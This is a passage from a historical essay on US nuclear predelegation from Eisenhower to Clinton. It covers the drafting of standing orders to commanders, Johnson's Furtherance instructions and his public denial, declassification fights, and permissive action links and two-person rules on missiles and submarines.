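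This is a sensible way to grade the immediate harm but a poorer guide to the chance of a mistake, because commanders had the most freedom where attackers were hardest to identify. To stop an "imminent" missile launch from the sea, an officer had to judge what a submerged submarine was about to do. Lay had already noticed that the August 1958 draft let commanders assume that an unidentified submarine or aircraft taking part in an attack belonged to the Soviet bloc. He asked whether fighting in the Middle East might lead a country there to attack American forces. Under the draft, a commander could have answered such an attack as though Moscow had ordered it.

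The draft's examples of an attack also included a submarine trying to enter a major American port while submerged. Lay commented dryly that one such submarine was presumably enough to count as a major assault.

The duty to consult was weaker when forces overseas were attacked. A commander who believed he was about to lose his army did not have to keep trying to reach Washington before acting. This exception covered the more likely of the two emergencies in which a commander could strike targets on land. The National Security Archive notes that American presidents regarded a clash involving forces overseas, for example over Berlin, as one of the most likely ways for a war with the Soviet Union to start.

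The ban on striking the Soviet Union did more to contain such a war. If the Soviet army attacked in Germany and left the United States alone, no general could respond on his own authority by bombing Moscow. The earlier draft that Lay reviewed was looser, with one paragraph allowing nuclear weapons against all attacking forces, "including those within Sino-Soviet Bloc territory". Lay agreed that this was consistent with defence, but warned that with long-range weapons it could become "equivalent to retaliation". A general might strike an airfield deep inside Russia and justify it as protecting his troops.

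Even under the rule Bundy described, which exempted only the Soviet Union, a commander could use nuclear weapons against hostile forces in East Germany or Poland. The National Security Archive doubts that Soviet leaders would have accepted a nuclear war limited to Europe, since they publicly rejected the idea.

Retaliation for an attack on the United States would have been much larger. In June 1961 the Joint Chiefs estimated the effects of the first Single Integrated Operational Plan, the combined war plan of the Air Force and the Navy. Burr's documentary history reports that a full attack under the plan would have killed about 108 million people in the Soviet Union. Historians do not know exactly how the instructions related to that plan, but a SAC commander who retaliated on his own authority would have needed a prepared plan, and from April 1961 this was the one he had.

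The SAC order limited retaliation to "the enemy identified as responsible for the attack". This was an important safeguard, but it depended on the commander knowing who had attacked. The Joint Chiefs had reserved the decision for the president partly because he would know this, and they could hardly assume the same of a general who had just lost contact with Washington.

### How the wording changed

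The 1957 authorisation could not take effect without the State Department's consent, so Secretary of State John Foster Dulles had a say in what was otherwise a military document. A week before Eisenhower signed it, two of Dulles's officials, Smith and Bowie (1957), advised Dulles in *Use of Nuclear Weapons* to accept its central idea and agree to advance authority for the SAC commander in case a nuclear attack cut communication with the president.

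Dulles worried more about allies. On 27 June 1958 he and other officials met Eisenhower to settle two disputes between the State Department and the Pentagon. In the first, the State Department had argued that keeping nuclear weapons under the president's control had great political advantage, but Dulles did not press the point. The second was over whether a commander defending forces on foreign soil must respect agreements with the host government.

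According to Burr's account of notes by Eisenhower's aide Andrew Goodpaster, Dulles expected the instructions to leak, after which allied governments might demand restrictions on nuclear use or even try to expel American forces. Eisenhower was less troubled because he meant to let only six or seven top commanders read the instructions, and they would have to certify that they had shown them to nobody else. At the same meeting he objected to part of the draft, saying that giving authority to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", but he accepted that the need for speed could require "greater delegation".

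The meeting produced a compromise. Dulles got a clause that barred commanders from using nuclear weapons to defend forces abroad in violation of existing or future agreements with the country concerned. In return, the Pentagon got a promise that the State Department would review the agreements and try to revise any that hampered American forces in defending themselves. Officials would make only three copies of the amended text, and each commander would later receive his order in a single sealed copy.

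The new wording made the authority "subject to applicable agreements or understandings, if any". Lay saw that in one paragraph this phrase replaced a requirement for "the consent of the country sovereign over the territory involved", so the commander would now need consent only if some agreement called for it. The change had begun as a concession to allies, but in that paragraph it weakened their position.

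An ally's protection depended on what it had already negotiated. Burr's documentary history describes a survey of these arrangements from the 1961 Berlin crisis. The United States needed the prime minister's agreement to use bases in Britain, and the Japanese government's permission to launch combat operations from Japan. In West Germany, South Korea and Okinawa, it faced "no limitations" on the use of nuclear weapons. West Germany was therefore among the allies the clause protected least, although a conventional assault on major American forces seemed most likely there.

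On 10 September 1958 Gordon Gray, Eisenhower's special assistant for national security, flew out to bring him the amended draft of the instructions. In *Memorandum for Record of Meeting Between Eisenhower and Gray*, Gray recalls suggesting that the president might not find it worthwhile to go through the text paragraph by paragraph. Eisenhower still had questions, and officials had to bring the instructions back to him on 19 December, as the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* records.

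In December 1958 Eisenhower was concerned about how far down the chain of command the authority might spread. The 1957 authorisation had allowed it to extend, where necessary, as far as the commanders of numbered field armies, fleets and air forces. The August 1958 draft named heads of joint task forces and other commands of similar standing as possible holders. Eisenhower now wanted no commander to pass the authority to a subordinate without specific presidential approval. According to the National Security Archive, his example was the commander of the Seventh Army in Europe. That was a numbered field army, the level he had been willing to consider nineteen months earlier.

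That change reduced the danger of unauthorised use more than most of the others, because it limited the number of people who could misjudge an attack or exceed their orders. But an enemy who could kill the president and six or seven generals would still leave nobody with authority to retaliate. Eisenhower evidently preferred that risk to letting army commanders in Germany decide for themselves.

Eisenhower returned to the wording of the instructions again on 2 November 1959, in a letter to Thomas Gates, the deputy secretary of defense. He wanted to avoid "giving license" to the Pentagon or the commanders, and he asked to approve any supplementary guidance on how commanders should obtain the government's consent to use nuclear weapons. He also told Gates to meet the authorised commanders in person and make sure they were of "one mind" about the "letter and spirit" of the instructions.

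Careful drafting could not prevent every disagreement over wording like General Partridge's the year before, but a conversation with Gates could reveal such disagreements before the instructions had to be used. That conversation could not easily extend to the staff officers who would help a commander carry out the instructions, because the commander had to certify that they had never seen the text. The full list of people who knew about the instructions is still secret, so it is unclear whether a deputy who took over from a dead commander would have known that the permission existed.

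### What the censors still withhold

The government released the general instructions in April 2001 with parts cut out. The Defense Department's representative on the appeals panel apparently objected to full release because some of the text related to war plans then in effect, even though the document was more than forty years old. In 1998, the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* had cited unnamed sources who said some elements of predelegation still existed. The White House declined to comment.

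The individual orders have larger gaps. Censors withheld three whole pages of the order to SAC and six of the order to the Atlantic commander. They cut the European commander's order most heavily. In the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Europe*, even the subject line is missing. The readable part confirms that the commander could use nuclear weapons to defend American forces abroad and to retaliate for a nuclear attack on the United States, but it omits nearly everything about how. Historians can therefore learn least about the limits on the commander most likely to face a large conventional attack. The surviving copies of all three orders are also incomplete, and a line through each page suggests that later versions may have replaced them.

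In 1998, the National Security Archive left open whether the detailed wording had "holes" that gave commanders more discretion than Eisenhower intended. The 2001 release answered part of the question. The visible rules are cautious, but the missing pages could contain further restrictions or permissions.

### Why a cautious president delegated at all

Peter Roman, a political scientist, called the arrangement "Ike's Hair Trigger" in a 1998 article that Burr describes as the basic study of Eisenhower's decisions. Roman asked why the civilians in charge had "willingly reduced their control" over something so important and accepted the greater danger. The government released the first of the documents shortly after he wrote, and they only partly support his title. The SAC commander could retaliate against the Soviet Union only after a confirmed nuclear attack and a complete failure of communication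 with the country's leaders. The title better fits defence against bombers and submarines, where he could fire without calling anyone.

Burr begins his explanation with Eisenhower's view of deterrence. American and NATO plans in the 1950s already called for early use of nuclear weapons in any major war in central Europe, so responding to a conventional assault with nuclear weapons was established policy, although Eisenhower had reservations about authorising it in advance. Eisenhower also believed that Soviet leaders would not make decisions that would destroy their own country. If he was right, commanders would probably never need the permission, and he could tolerate the risk of granting it.

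Eisenhower's belief that Moscow would not attack explains why he accepted that a general might order a nuclear strike in a real war, but it does less to explain why he accepted the risk of a strike ordered by mistake. The belief gave no protection against a commander who wrongly thought an attack had begun, and if it was correct, any apparent attack was more likely to be a false alarm. Eisenhower kept returning to the danger of error in the drafts, and the orders required each commander to ensure that nobody assumed the authority "through accident or misinformation".

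Eisenhower probably relied heavily on trust in his senior commanders. Burr finds that he was very confident they would not exceed their instructions and start a catastrophe. Eisenhower had commanded the Allied armies in Europe and knew the military profession firsthand. David Rosenberg, a historian of American nuclear strategy, was more cautious when he welcomed the 2001 release, saying it showed the degree of control that Eisenhower "thought that he had". The documents record what the president wrote and intended, but no war tested how the commanders would have applied his instructions.

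Burr has also suggested that presidents issued the instructions partly to reduce the danger of an all-out nuclear exchange. Without instructions, a commander in Germany might have done nothing, or might have used everything he had. The instructions permitted him to defend his forces but clearly prohibited him from attacking the Soviet Union. But the main American war plan, once the military had one, called for massive use of nuclear weapons from the start, so a carefully limited permission was of little use to a general.

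The drafting record supports Burr's account better than it supports the idea of a hair trigger. Eisenhower narrowed the group who held the authority, raised the standard of proof and reserved the decision to retaliate for himself as long as he could be reached. Roman's question is still relevant to the permission to use nuclear weapons against conventional attacks overseas. Fear of decapitation does not explain that permission, because a Soviet offensive in Germany would not by itself have touched Washington, and the president would probably have been alive and looking for a way to stop the war. Eisenhower let his generals act anyway because the battle might be lost, or communications with Europe cut, before he could decide.

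On 19 January 1961, the day before John F. Kennedy's inauguration, Eisenhower and Goodpaster showed him the book containing the instructions and explained that it existed so that the United States "could not be caught by surprise". Within two weeks, Bundy warned Kennedy about the instructions, particularly as they applied to a conventional attack. Bundy said a subordinate commander "faced with a substantial Russian military action" could start "the thermonuclear holocaust ..." if he could not reach the White House. Kennedy left the instructions in place because, according to Burr, he did not want to overturn a major military decision by the man who had commanded the D-Day landings.

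## Furtherance: a standing order that outlived its assumptions

Kennedy kept Eisenhower's instructions but changed the war plan commanders would have used to carry them out. The first Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP) called for launching thousands of nuclear weapons at the Soviet Union and its allies more or less at once. Kennedy and his secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, found this too rigid, and in 1961 and 1962 they approved arrangements to split the plan into separate options (Burr, 2025). The revised plan also let a president spare a particular country by ordering a "withhold". By 1963 a president who survived an attack had some choice of reply, but the instructions for a general who had lost contact with him still dated from 1959.

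Lyndon Johnson inherited this system abruptly. As vice president he had sent back the satchel that Kennedy's military aides provided for him. When Kennedy was shot in Dallas on 22 November 1963, Ira Gearhart, the Army warrant officer carrying the football, was at the back of the motorcade. He rushed it to the hospital room where Johnson was sitting, while Pentagon officials worried about where Gearhart had gone.

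### Johnson signs the inherited text

On 4 March 1964 the Joint Chiefs of Staff brought Johnson a redraft of the instructions, by then code-named Furtherance. *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) describes the handwritten notes of Johnson's military aide, General Chester Clifton. If commanders were "unable to get President", the vice president would decide, and if there was no vice president, "the power is in McNamara's hands".

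There was no vice president in March 1964, because nobody had filled the office since Johnson left it to become president. By law the next in line was the Speaker of the House, who is not mentioned in Clifton's notes. Johnson and his advisers apparently assumed that control of the weapons would go straight to the secretary of defense. In effect they had replaced constitutional succession with devolution of command, and nothing in the notes suggests that anyone objected.

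McNamara asked for formal approval on 14 March. The State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1964-1968, Volume X, National Security Policy* reproduces his memorandum with nine lines cut. He presented the redraft as a tidying-up, with a simpler format and changes by the Joint Chiefs to make it "editorially compatible" with the wording of current plans. He gave 3 December 1959 as the date on which Eisenhower had approved the instructions then in use.

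Johnson approved the redraft on 26 March, on the understanding that it was "basically the same" as Eisenhower's version. In the same memorandum he said he had asked his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, to discuss with McNamara and Secretary of State Dean Rusk whether the instructions needed a substantive review. Five days later Bundy told Rusk that this would have to wait for studies by the Joint Staff, the officers who work for the Joint Chiefs.

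Johnson thus put the instructions into effect before anyone had settled whether they still made sense. A list of papers in his presidential library shows that officials at the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon exchanged memoranda about Furtherance from 1965 to 1967. The revision came in October 1968, three months before he left office.

### What Furtherance required

According to Burr, the instructions called for a "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States. Commanders were to strike both countries no matter which one had attacked, and even if the attack was conventional or accidental.

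The drafters had defined the target area broadly. According to a March 1964 document, General Andrew Goodpaster, Eisenhower's former aide and by then a member of the Joint Staff, explained that "Sino-Soviet" in the instructions covered every country in the bloc and all the satellites except Yugoslavia (National Security Archive, 2018). Fallout from strikes on Hungary, Romania, Bulgaria and Albania would have harmed Yugoslavia anyway.

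Treating all these countries as one enemy had looked more reasonable in 1957, when Eisenhower signed the original authorisation. But after planners created the first SIOP in 1960, General David Shoup, the commandant of the Marine Corps, argued that it was "unfair" to attack China if China had done nothing. By 1964 Moscow and Beijing were rivals, and the guidance for that year's SIOP let a president hold back all strikes on China and also spare Albania, Bulgaria or Romania.

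The two sets of documents had come to treat Romania differently. In the autumn of 1963 its foreign minister told Rusk that Moscow had not consulted Romania during the Cuban missile crisis and had placed no nuclear weapons there. Rusk assured him that American military planning would take this into account. The SIOP guidance did so, but Furtherance still counted Romania as part of the enemy. A general following its instructions would therefore have bombed the country despite Rusk's assurance, which a living president could have honoured.

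The instructions were also based on an older view of the nuclear balance. In the 1950s American planners could hope that an overwhelming blow would destroy most of the Soviet force. In September 1963 General Leon Johnson told Kennedy that the United States would suffer unacceptable damage in a nuclear war whatever it did. By then, an all-out reply to a small attack would have been close to suicidal, because the Soviet Union would have answered with everything it had left.

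Missiles also made small attacks more plausible. Eisenhower's first instructions were written for large, deliberate attacks, but a faulty missile or a single disobedient crew could destroy an American city without anyone in Moscow having decided on war. If that city was Washington, commanders would have faced a nuclear explosion, a missing president and dead telephone lines, and Furtherance called for a full nuclear attack on both the Soviet Union and China in those circumstances.

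Exactly what that destruction would have involved is less clear, because historians do not know how closely commanders planned to follow the largest SIOP options when acting on Furtherance. The available figures give some idea of the scale. A 1962 estimate put Soviet deaths at 70 million if the United States struck both military and urban targets without warning. In 1969 the smallest SIOP option assigned about 1,750 weapons to Soviet nuclear forces.

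### The meeting of 14 October 1968

Clark Clifford, McNamara's successor as secretary of defense, recommended changes in a memorandum of 25 September 1968. Johnson discussed them in the Cabinet Room on 14 October, a day he spent mostly on the Vietnam War and a proposed bombing halt. Clifford, Rusk and Bundy's successor, Walt Rostow, joined him. The military officers present included Joint Chiefs chairman General Earle Wheeler, Admiral Thomas Moorer of the Navy, General John McConnell of the Air Force and General Leonard Chapman of the Marine Corps. The attendance list also includes Senator Richard Russell and General William Westmoreland, the Army's chief of staff, but Burr thinks they probably arrived after this discussion.

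The National Security Archive's *Notes of the President's Meeting* (1968), taken by White House aide Tom Johnson, record the exchange in fewer than 250 words. Clifford explained that the instructions were meant to prevent a breakdown in the chain of command if the president "has been killed or cannot be found". He then proposed three changes.

- Commanders would no longer have to launch a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China. They could strike one of them and could limit the strike, since the attack might be small or accidental.
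- They would answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons, whereas the existing plan called for nuclear ones.
- They would receive two documents where previously there had been one.

Rostow called the revision essential and said of the old arrangement, "This was dangerous." Wheeler reported that he had consulted all the chiefs and commanders, and the other officers agreed in turn. The notes record no question from the president, who approved the changes the next day.

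The third change dealt with a weakness in the earlier orders, which had required commanders to respect agreements with host countries. The second document summarized those agreements as of 8 October 1968. It listed which allies held American weapons, which allowed the use of bases and which expected to be consulted. Some of this had changed since the Berlin crisis of 1961. France, for example, had left NATO's military structure, and American forces could no longer use French bases.

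The new instructions also explained how a commander's "personal authority" would pass to someone else if he was unavailable, at least in the four commands with the largest nuclear responsibilities. Under Eisenhower's secrecy rules, a deputy might not even have known that the orders existed.

Before the revision could take effect, the Pentagon had to brief every commander, which it did on 4 November, and the Joint Chiefs then had to set a date, which censors still withhold. The order that Rostow had called dangerous therefore presumably remained in force for at least three more weeks.

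Burr sees the second change as a step towards a policy of no first use, under which the United States would never be the first to use nuclear weapons in a war. NATO had moved in a similar direction in 1967, when its defence ministers approved a strategy that relied less on an automatic nuclear response. But the second change bound only commanders acting without the president, and Johnson could still have ordered the use of nuclear weapons in a conventional war. The change mattered more for predelegation. Fear of decapitation had never explained very well why a general in Germany was allowed to start a nuclear war to save his army, and the change apparently withdrew that permission.

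The war plans may not have allowed for the first change. Neither Clifford nor Rostow defined a "limited response", and if the smallest prepared option used well over a thousand weapons, a commander would have had to improvise anything smaller in the middle of an attack. Years after Johnson had told his generals to be selective, Richard Nixon and Jimmy Carter pressed the Pentagon for limited options, in directives of 1974 and 1980. They evidently still found the president's own choices too blunt.

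### Two accounts of one order

Clifford's description is hard to reconcile with the summary Bundy gave Johnson four years earlier. Bundy (1964) wrote in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)* that the authorised retaliation for an attack on the United States was "a strategic attack on the Soviet Union", and he did not mention China. For an assault on forces overseas, the rules he described allowed nuclear weapons against the attacking forces but not against the Soviet Union itself.

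The evidence on China favours Clifford. Goodpaster's explanation dates from the same month as Johnson's approval and plainly includes China. Bundy was writing a one-page brief for a president in the middle of an election campaign, and he may have named only the main enemy.

The conflict over conventional attacks may be smaller than it looks. Clifford listed the full response separately from the nuclear response to a conventional attack, which could be the rule Bundy had described for forces overseas. If so, both men were right, and neither meant that the United States would destroy the Soviet Union over a conventional raid. The National Security Archive's 2018 account supports this reading: commanders could launch the all-out attack only after confirming a nuclear detonation on American territory. In the Archive's 2012 account, written by Burr, the full response followed even a conventional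 attack. Clifford's words, "if we were attacked", fit either version. An accidental nuclear strike would have met even the stricter condition, so there was a danger of answering an accident with full-scale war under either version.

The Eisenhower-era order to Strategic Air Command had limited retaliation to the enemy responsible for the attack. Its drafters may have regarded the whole communist bloc as a single enemy, so that the limit never protected China. Or the 1964 redraft may have dropped the limit, in which case Johnson signed something less like Eisenhower's version than he believed. Censors have removed nearly all of the 1964 text, so there is no firm answer yet.

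### The denial of 1964 and the case for secrecy

Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate in the 1964 election, made predelegation a campaign issue. Less than six months after approving the Furtherance instructions, Johnson responded in a speech in Seattle on 16 September that he alone controlled the use of nuclear weapons.

Six days after the speech, Bundy advised Johnson that his position was inaccurate and open "to the charge of deception". Johnson could stand by it, Bundy wrote, but he would do better to acknowledge that presidential instructions already existed for "very specialized contingencies". One risk was that Eisenhower, a Republican who had signed the original instructions, might contradict him. In his summary of the rules on 23 September, Bundy suggested that public statements might distinguish between firing at bombers or submarines and destroying cities, which would have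 let Johnson acknowledge only the less drastic part of the policy. According to the National Security Archive, Johnson did not correct the record.

Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on American nuclear war plans before leaking the Pentagon Papers, thought this kind of secrecy was self-defeating. In *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), he accepted that the best reason for predelegation was to ensure that an attack on Washington could not stop the United States from retaliating. But predelegation deters such an attack only if the enemy knows about it. A Soviet planner who believed Johnson's speech would have concluded that killing the president might prevent retaliation.

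How much deterrence the secrecy cost is uncertain, because Soviet planners had reasons not to believe him. General Partridge had disclosed the air defence authority in 1957, and according to the Los Angeles Times, defence specialists had long assumed that wider permission existed. Moscow probably suspected it too. Ellsberg's argument still holds against a deliberate denial, which could only weaken that suspicion. (The Soviet Union later hid its own system, Perimeter, and ran into the same problem.)

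Officials had several reasons to keep the instructions secret. Dulles had feared trouble with allied governments if they leaked. Disclosure might also have alarmed Americans who believed the president alone controlled the weapons, and Johnson had an election to win. An enemy who knew the arrangements in detail could have tried to defeat them, for instance by killing both the president and the few commanders who held the authority.

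The last reason justifies hiding the names and procedures, but it does not require the government to deny that any instructions exist. Bundy's proposed statement would have revealed nothing an attacker could use. Concern about allies and voters explains the denial much better.

Burr reports that secrecy inside the government kept even people writing top secret studies on weaknesses in nuclear command from freely discussing predelegation. They were best placed to notice that the instructions no longer matched the war plan. Secrecy doesn't explain the whole delay, since the exchange of 1965 to 1967 shows that some officials knew there were problems. McNamara knew the instructions well and spent years arguing for more flexible nuclear plans, and Burr can't explain why he left the instructions unchanged.

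### From Nixon to Clinton

Johnson's staff apparently passed the Furtherance papers to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's incoming national security adviser. The available documents do not show whether Nixon changed the policy.

The instructions, or some version of them, outlasted his presidency. Gerald Ford took the oath at noon on 9 August 1974, after Nixon resigned, and was briefed on the SIOP that afternoon. The same day he sent Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger a memorandum that put into effect instructions for using nuclear weapons in a national emergency. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* traces these procedures to the Eisenhower administration. Johnson had taken four months to approve his version. Ford may have acted faster because the authority now needed each new president's signature, or only because his aides wanted no doubt about it on such an unusual day.

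At House subcommittee hearings on the control of nuclear weapons in March 1976, retired vice admiral Gerald Miller testified that NORAD had received delegated authority under tight restrictions, but he seriously doubted that Eisenhower had delegated it more widely. The documents later proved him wrong. According to Feaver and Geers, the reported plan to revoke at least some of the commanders' authority also dates from 1976. It is not publicly known whether the hearings were connected to the plan or whether Ford carried it out.

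Under Carter and Reagan, the government put more effort into keeping a lawful successor alive and informed. Carter gave his vice president, Walter Mondale, a nuclear football, and later administrations continued the practice. Officials also made elaborate continuity-of-government plans to preserve the line of succession through a nuclear attack. Burr considers these plans an answer to the same problem as predelegation. If they work, a civilian makes the launch decision and no general needs advance permission.

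However, they depend on the right people and equipment being together at the right moment. When a gunman shot Reagan in March 1981, his staff rushed him to hospital and left the aide with the football behind at the Washington Hilton. Reagan was also separated from the card with the codes that identify a president to the Pentagon. Burr writes that the card turned up in a shoe, but Knight-Boyle writes in *All the King's Weapons*, a 2025 Federation of American Scientists study, that the FBI recovered it from a hospital rubbish bin.

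Officials in the Reagan years would not say whether predelegation continued alongside these plans. Donald Latham, an assistant secretary of defense, told the *New Yorker* in 1985 that there were contingency plans he could not discuss. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, later wrote that President Clinton and his defense secretary, William Perry, "quietly rolled back" predelegation around 1993 but left launch codes spread among military units. If Blair was right, they withdrew the authority to launch but left much of the capability in place. The unnamed sources who told reporters in 1998 that some elements survived may have meant what Clinton kept, or their account may conflict with Blair's.

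### What the government has released

Nearly everything known for certain about this history comes from documents that the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University, pressed the government to release. The first batch, released in March 1998, was heavily censored. The group appealed, and within months a government panel released fuller texts, including Bundy's summary. In that round of decisions, the panel overruled the Pentagon and other agencies on 81 of 96 documents.

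The panel could not overrule the Department of Energy, which has separate legal powers over some nuclear information. The department deleted a reference to a country that had hosted American bombers and nuclear storage sites. The National Security Archive guessed that the country was Morocco, Britain or Spain, and pointed out that the public had known for years that all three had hosted American weapons.

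Eisenhower's general instructions followed in May 2001. In 2003, the Johnson library released the notes of the October 1968 meeting with most of the discussion removed. The National Archives rejected an appeal in 2010, but the panel released the full text in November 2012, nine years after the original request. Goodpaster's explanation of "Sino-Soviet" became public in 2018.

Reviewers have sometimes withheld text that was already declassified. When Burr published the 1968 notes, he compared two releases of an October 1968 cable from the Joint Chiefs about carrying out the war plans. Reviewers in the 1990s had released the full opening paragraph, which said that the president controls the use of the SIOP, but later reviewers deleted it.

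The government states that same fact openly elsewhere. In November 2024 the Pentagon told Congress that the president "remains the sole authority to direct U.S. nuclear employment", as Knight-Boyle reports. This official position doesn't rule out predelegation. On the legal theory that Feaver and Geers defend, the president can remain the sole authority while a standing order to his generals is in force. Johnson made much the same claim of sole authority in Seattle after he had signed such an order. As of 2026, it is not publicly known whether any president since has withdrawn the last of these instructions.

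## Locks, codes and two-person rules

If a president cancels a general's permission to use nuclear weapons but the general's staff still have working codes, they can send an order that crews will obey. Conversely, a lock can leave a general with permission to use the weapons but no means of doing so.

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock on a nuclear weapon or its launcher. Nobody can arm or launch the weapon without the right code. Crews use separate codes to check that a launch order is authentic. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, was once a launch officer in an underground centre in Montana. In *Loose Cannons*, Blair (2020) recalls opening the safe and taking out the launch keys and authentication codes after a midnight message ordered his crew to prepare to fire.

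Crews use authentication codes to check whether a launch order is genuine, but officers determined to launch could ignore a failed check or act with no message at all. With an unlock code, the missile will not respond to the crew's keys until the code is entered. This step is called enabling, and a code controller quoted by Air Force Global Strike Command compares it to cocking a pistol. The crew must still give a separate "launch vote" to fire.

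### Kennedy's order of June 1962

Around 1960, several allied air forces in Europe kept fighter-bombers on alert with American nuclear bombs. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked whether the United States had legally "lost possession" of these weapons, according to OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence* (2020). President Kennedy also wondered whether American control "actually conformed to law". The National Security Archive reports that he and McGeorge Bundy stopped sending weapons to NATO allies until officials had begun planning to put locks on them. Officials feared that an ally might seize a weapon or a disturbed individual might try to fire one.

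Kennedy ordered the locks on 6 June 1962, in National Security Action Memorandum 160. The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) includes the advice he received from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, who listed four possible aims in rising order of technical difficulty:

- to stop a lone psychotic
- to meet the legal and political requirements of American control
- to prevent American or allied forces from using the weapons without authority in a crisis or a battle
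- to make the weapons useless to a group or a foreign power that seized them

Wiesner thought that existing safeguards already met the first aim, at least partly. The last aim would require weapons that destroyed themselves if anyone tried to bypass the lock, which engineers had not yet developed. He expected the available locks to give "probably decisive protection against individual psychotics" and to deter unauthorised use by troops in a crisis.

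He offered five programmes. The smallest cost $2.9 million and covered the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs for allied aircraft on alert. Kennedy chose the largest, which cost $23.4 million and covered every nuclear weapon in the NATO commands, including those of American units. In March 1963 the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the work priority over other programmes.

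By including American units, Kennedy agreed to lock weapons that Eisenhower's instructions allowed American commanders to use in an emergency. Wiesner did not expect the full programme to be finished before August 1964. Feaver and Geers report that during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, General Lauris Norstad, the NATO commander in Europe, received prior authority to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union attacked Western Europe. Most of the weapons he would have used presumably did not have the new locks yet.

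Even if every weapon had a lock, someone in the field might still have been able to use one. Wiesner pointed out that officials could keep the combinations "at any echelon of command". If circumstances demanded it, they could give the combination to the American custodian in the field, and the weapon would be as ready as before. The locks let the president decide who could use the weapons, and he could leave the existing arrangements in place.

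The main technical objection was that hastily built locks might make the weapons less reliable. Wiesner replied that the devices were simple and would not reduce reliability. He conceded that a weapon would be useless if its unlocking number never arrived from higher headquarters, but he saw this as a problem of communication and management. He argued that a headquarters able to send an order to fire could also send the number, but that answer depends on working communication links.

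Kennedy's order applied only to weapons in NATO commands. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off a decision on locks for the Minuteman, the main American land-based missile, until officials had studied a feasibility report. In 1974 Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger found that various tactical (short-range) nuclear weapons still lacked locks, and the services needed about two more years to finish fitting them.

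### Two people at the controls

Locks keep out people who do not have the code, while the two-person rule guards against people whose job gives them access. Blair (2015) describes the rule as a requirement that two qualified people be present, each watching the other, whenever anyone comes near nuclear weapons or their controls. A disturbed officer in a launch centre must therefore get past a colleague. How much this reduces the risk depends on how independent the two are.

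The two-person rule offers little protection against a false order from above. Both officers would check the message, find it valid, and obey it, as their training requires.

The two-person rule also relies on crews to follow it. Blair writes that Minuteman officers had always slept on duty, in violation of the rule, and that the Air Force tolerated it. In the 1970s Strategic Air Command (SAC) wanted to save money by employing fewer crews. Each officer would then be on alert more often, so SAC decided to let one of the pair nap. With one officer asleep, nobody could watch the other, so SAC needed a technical substitute for that oversight.

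Rivet Save, a programme that came out of an effort to cut staff, strengthened central control over hundreds of missiles. According to SAC's official history for 1977, which Blair quotes, it would end each launch centre's "independent launch capability" by removing the enable code from the centre. A new panel would instead accept a code that arrived with the launch order. The history thus confirms that the enable code had been in the launch centres until then.

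### The dispute over the zeros

Blair had already described the earlier system in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004). In January 2004 he asked Robert McNamara, the former secretary of defense, about the Minuteman locks. McNamara said that he had personally seen to their installation and considered them essential. According to Blair, SAC had installed the locks but quietly set them all to zeros, so every crew knew the combination, and in the early 1970s crews following the launch checklist had to make sure that nobody had dialled in any other digit. When Blair told him this, McNamara replied that he was "shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged".

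According to Blair, SAC worried less about an unauthorised launch than about a lock that might block a wartime order. SAC expected to have only minutes to fire before Soviet missiles arrived, and a wrong digit, or a code lost with a destroyed headquarters, could have left its missiles in their silos.

When the House Armed Services Committee asked about the claim, the Air Force denied it, writing that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable a MM ICBM" (a Minuteman missile). Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) relayed the Air Force's reply from *Foreign Policy*, which had seen the correspondence.

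Blair replied by citing the Air Force's own manuals. The 1973 edition stated that the code switches would be set to eight zeros under normal conditions, and its launch checklist had no step for entering anything else. The March 1978 edition was the first to mention an unlock code.

The manuals do not quite prove that the zeros were the code. The earlier one refers to a "secure code" that became available when a crew member turned a switch, so the zeros may have been only a switch setting, with the actual code stored in the equipment. In that case the Air Force's sentence could be literally true, but it would still be misleading, because the crew needed nothing from outside the launch centre to enable the missiles. SAC's history supports Blair on that point.

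Other parts of his account are weaker. According to Nextgov, he accused the Air Force of violating the spirit of Kennedy's 1962 directive, but that directive did not cover Minuteman. His 2004 column gives the impression that his letters to the Air Force and a 1977 article on terrorism led the service to activate the locks that year. His later paper instead attributes the change to the plan for smaller crews, an explanation with better documentary support.

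Rivet Save changed the SAC commander's position less than that of his crews. While the unlock code was in the launch centres, he could have carried out his standing instructions by sending an order that passed authentication. After 1977 he also needed the code. If his headquarters had it, he kept the ability to launch that junior officers lost.

### Why submarines went without

In February 1990 the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that the Navy was the only service that had not put PALs on its nuclear weapons. This is odd, because the programme Kennedy chose in 1962 included bombs for carrier aircraft in European waters. Either the Navy never fully carried out that part of the order or the newspaper's statement was too sweeping.

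The Navy argued that a lock would be redundant on missile submarines. Mel Lyman, a retired captain who worked on weapons safety, explained in an article for the Naval Submarine League that PALs were meant to stop two people on duty from starting a war by themselves. A submarine launch is complicated and requires many people. The captain and the executive officer each had to announce the order, and the missile crew had to hear both before acting.

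The size of the crew is a good safeguard against a mad captain. It protects less well if the whole crew reaches the same false conclusion, for example that war has begun because they have lost contact with shore during a crisis.

Submarine officers could reply that the rules did not let them act on such a conclusion. Holland (1988), a retired rear admiral, insisted that no strategic weapon could be used without a positive command from the president or his successors, so the weapon was ineffective if communications failed. But he was describing the crews' authority, and Knight-Boyle notes that their technical ability to launch after losing contact was not completely removed until 1997.

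Holland's rule also weakens the case against a lock. If a captain will never fire without a message, and the message carries the code, a working lock can only stop launches he would already refuse to make. The lock or the code could still fail when the order is genuine, but that risk is much smaller than the risk that a submarine is cut off and cannot retaliate, which anyone who adopts Holland's rule has already accepted.

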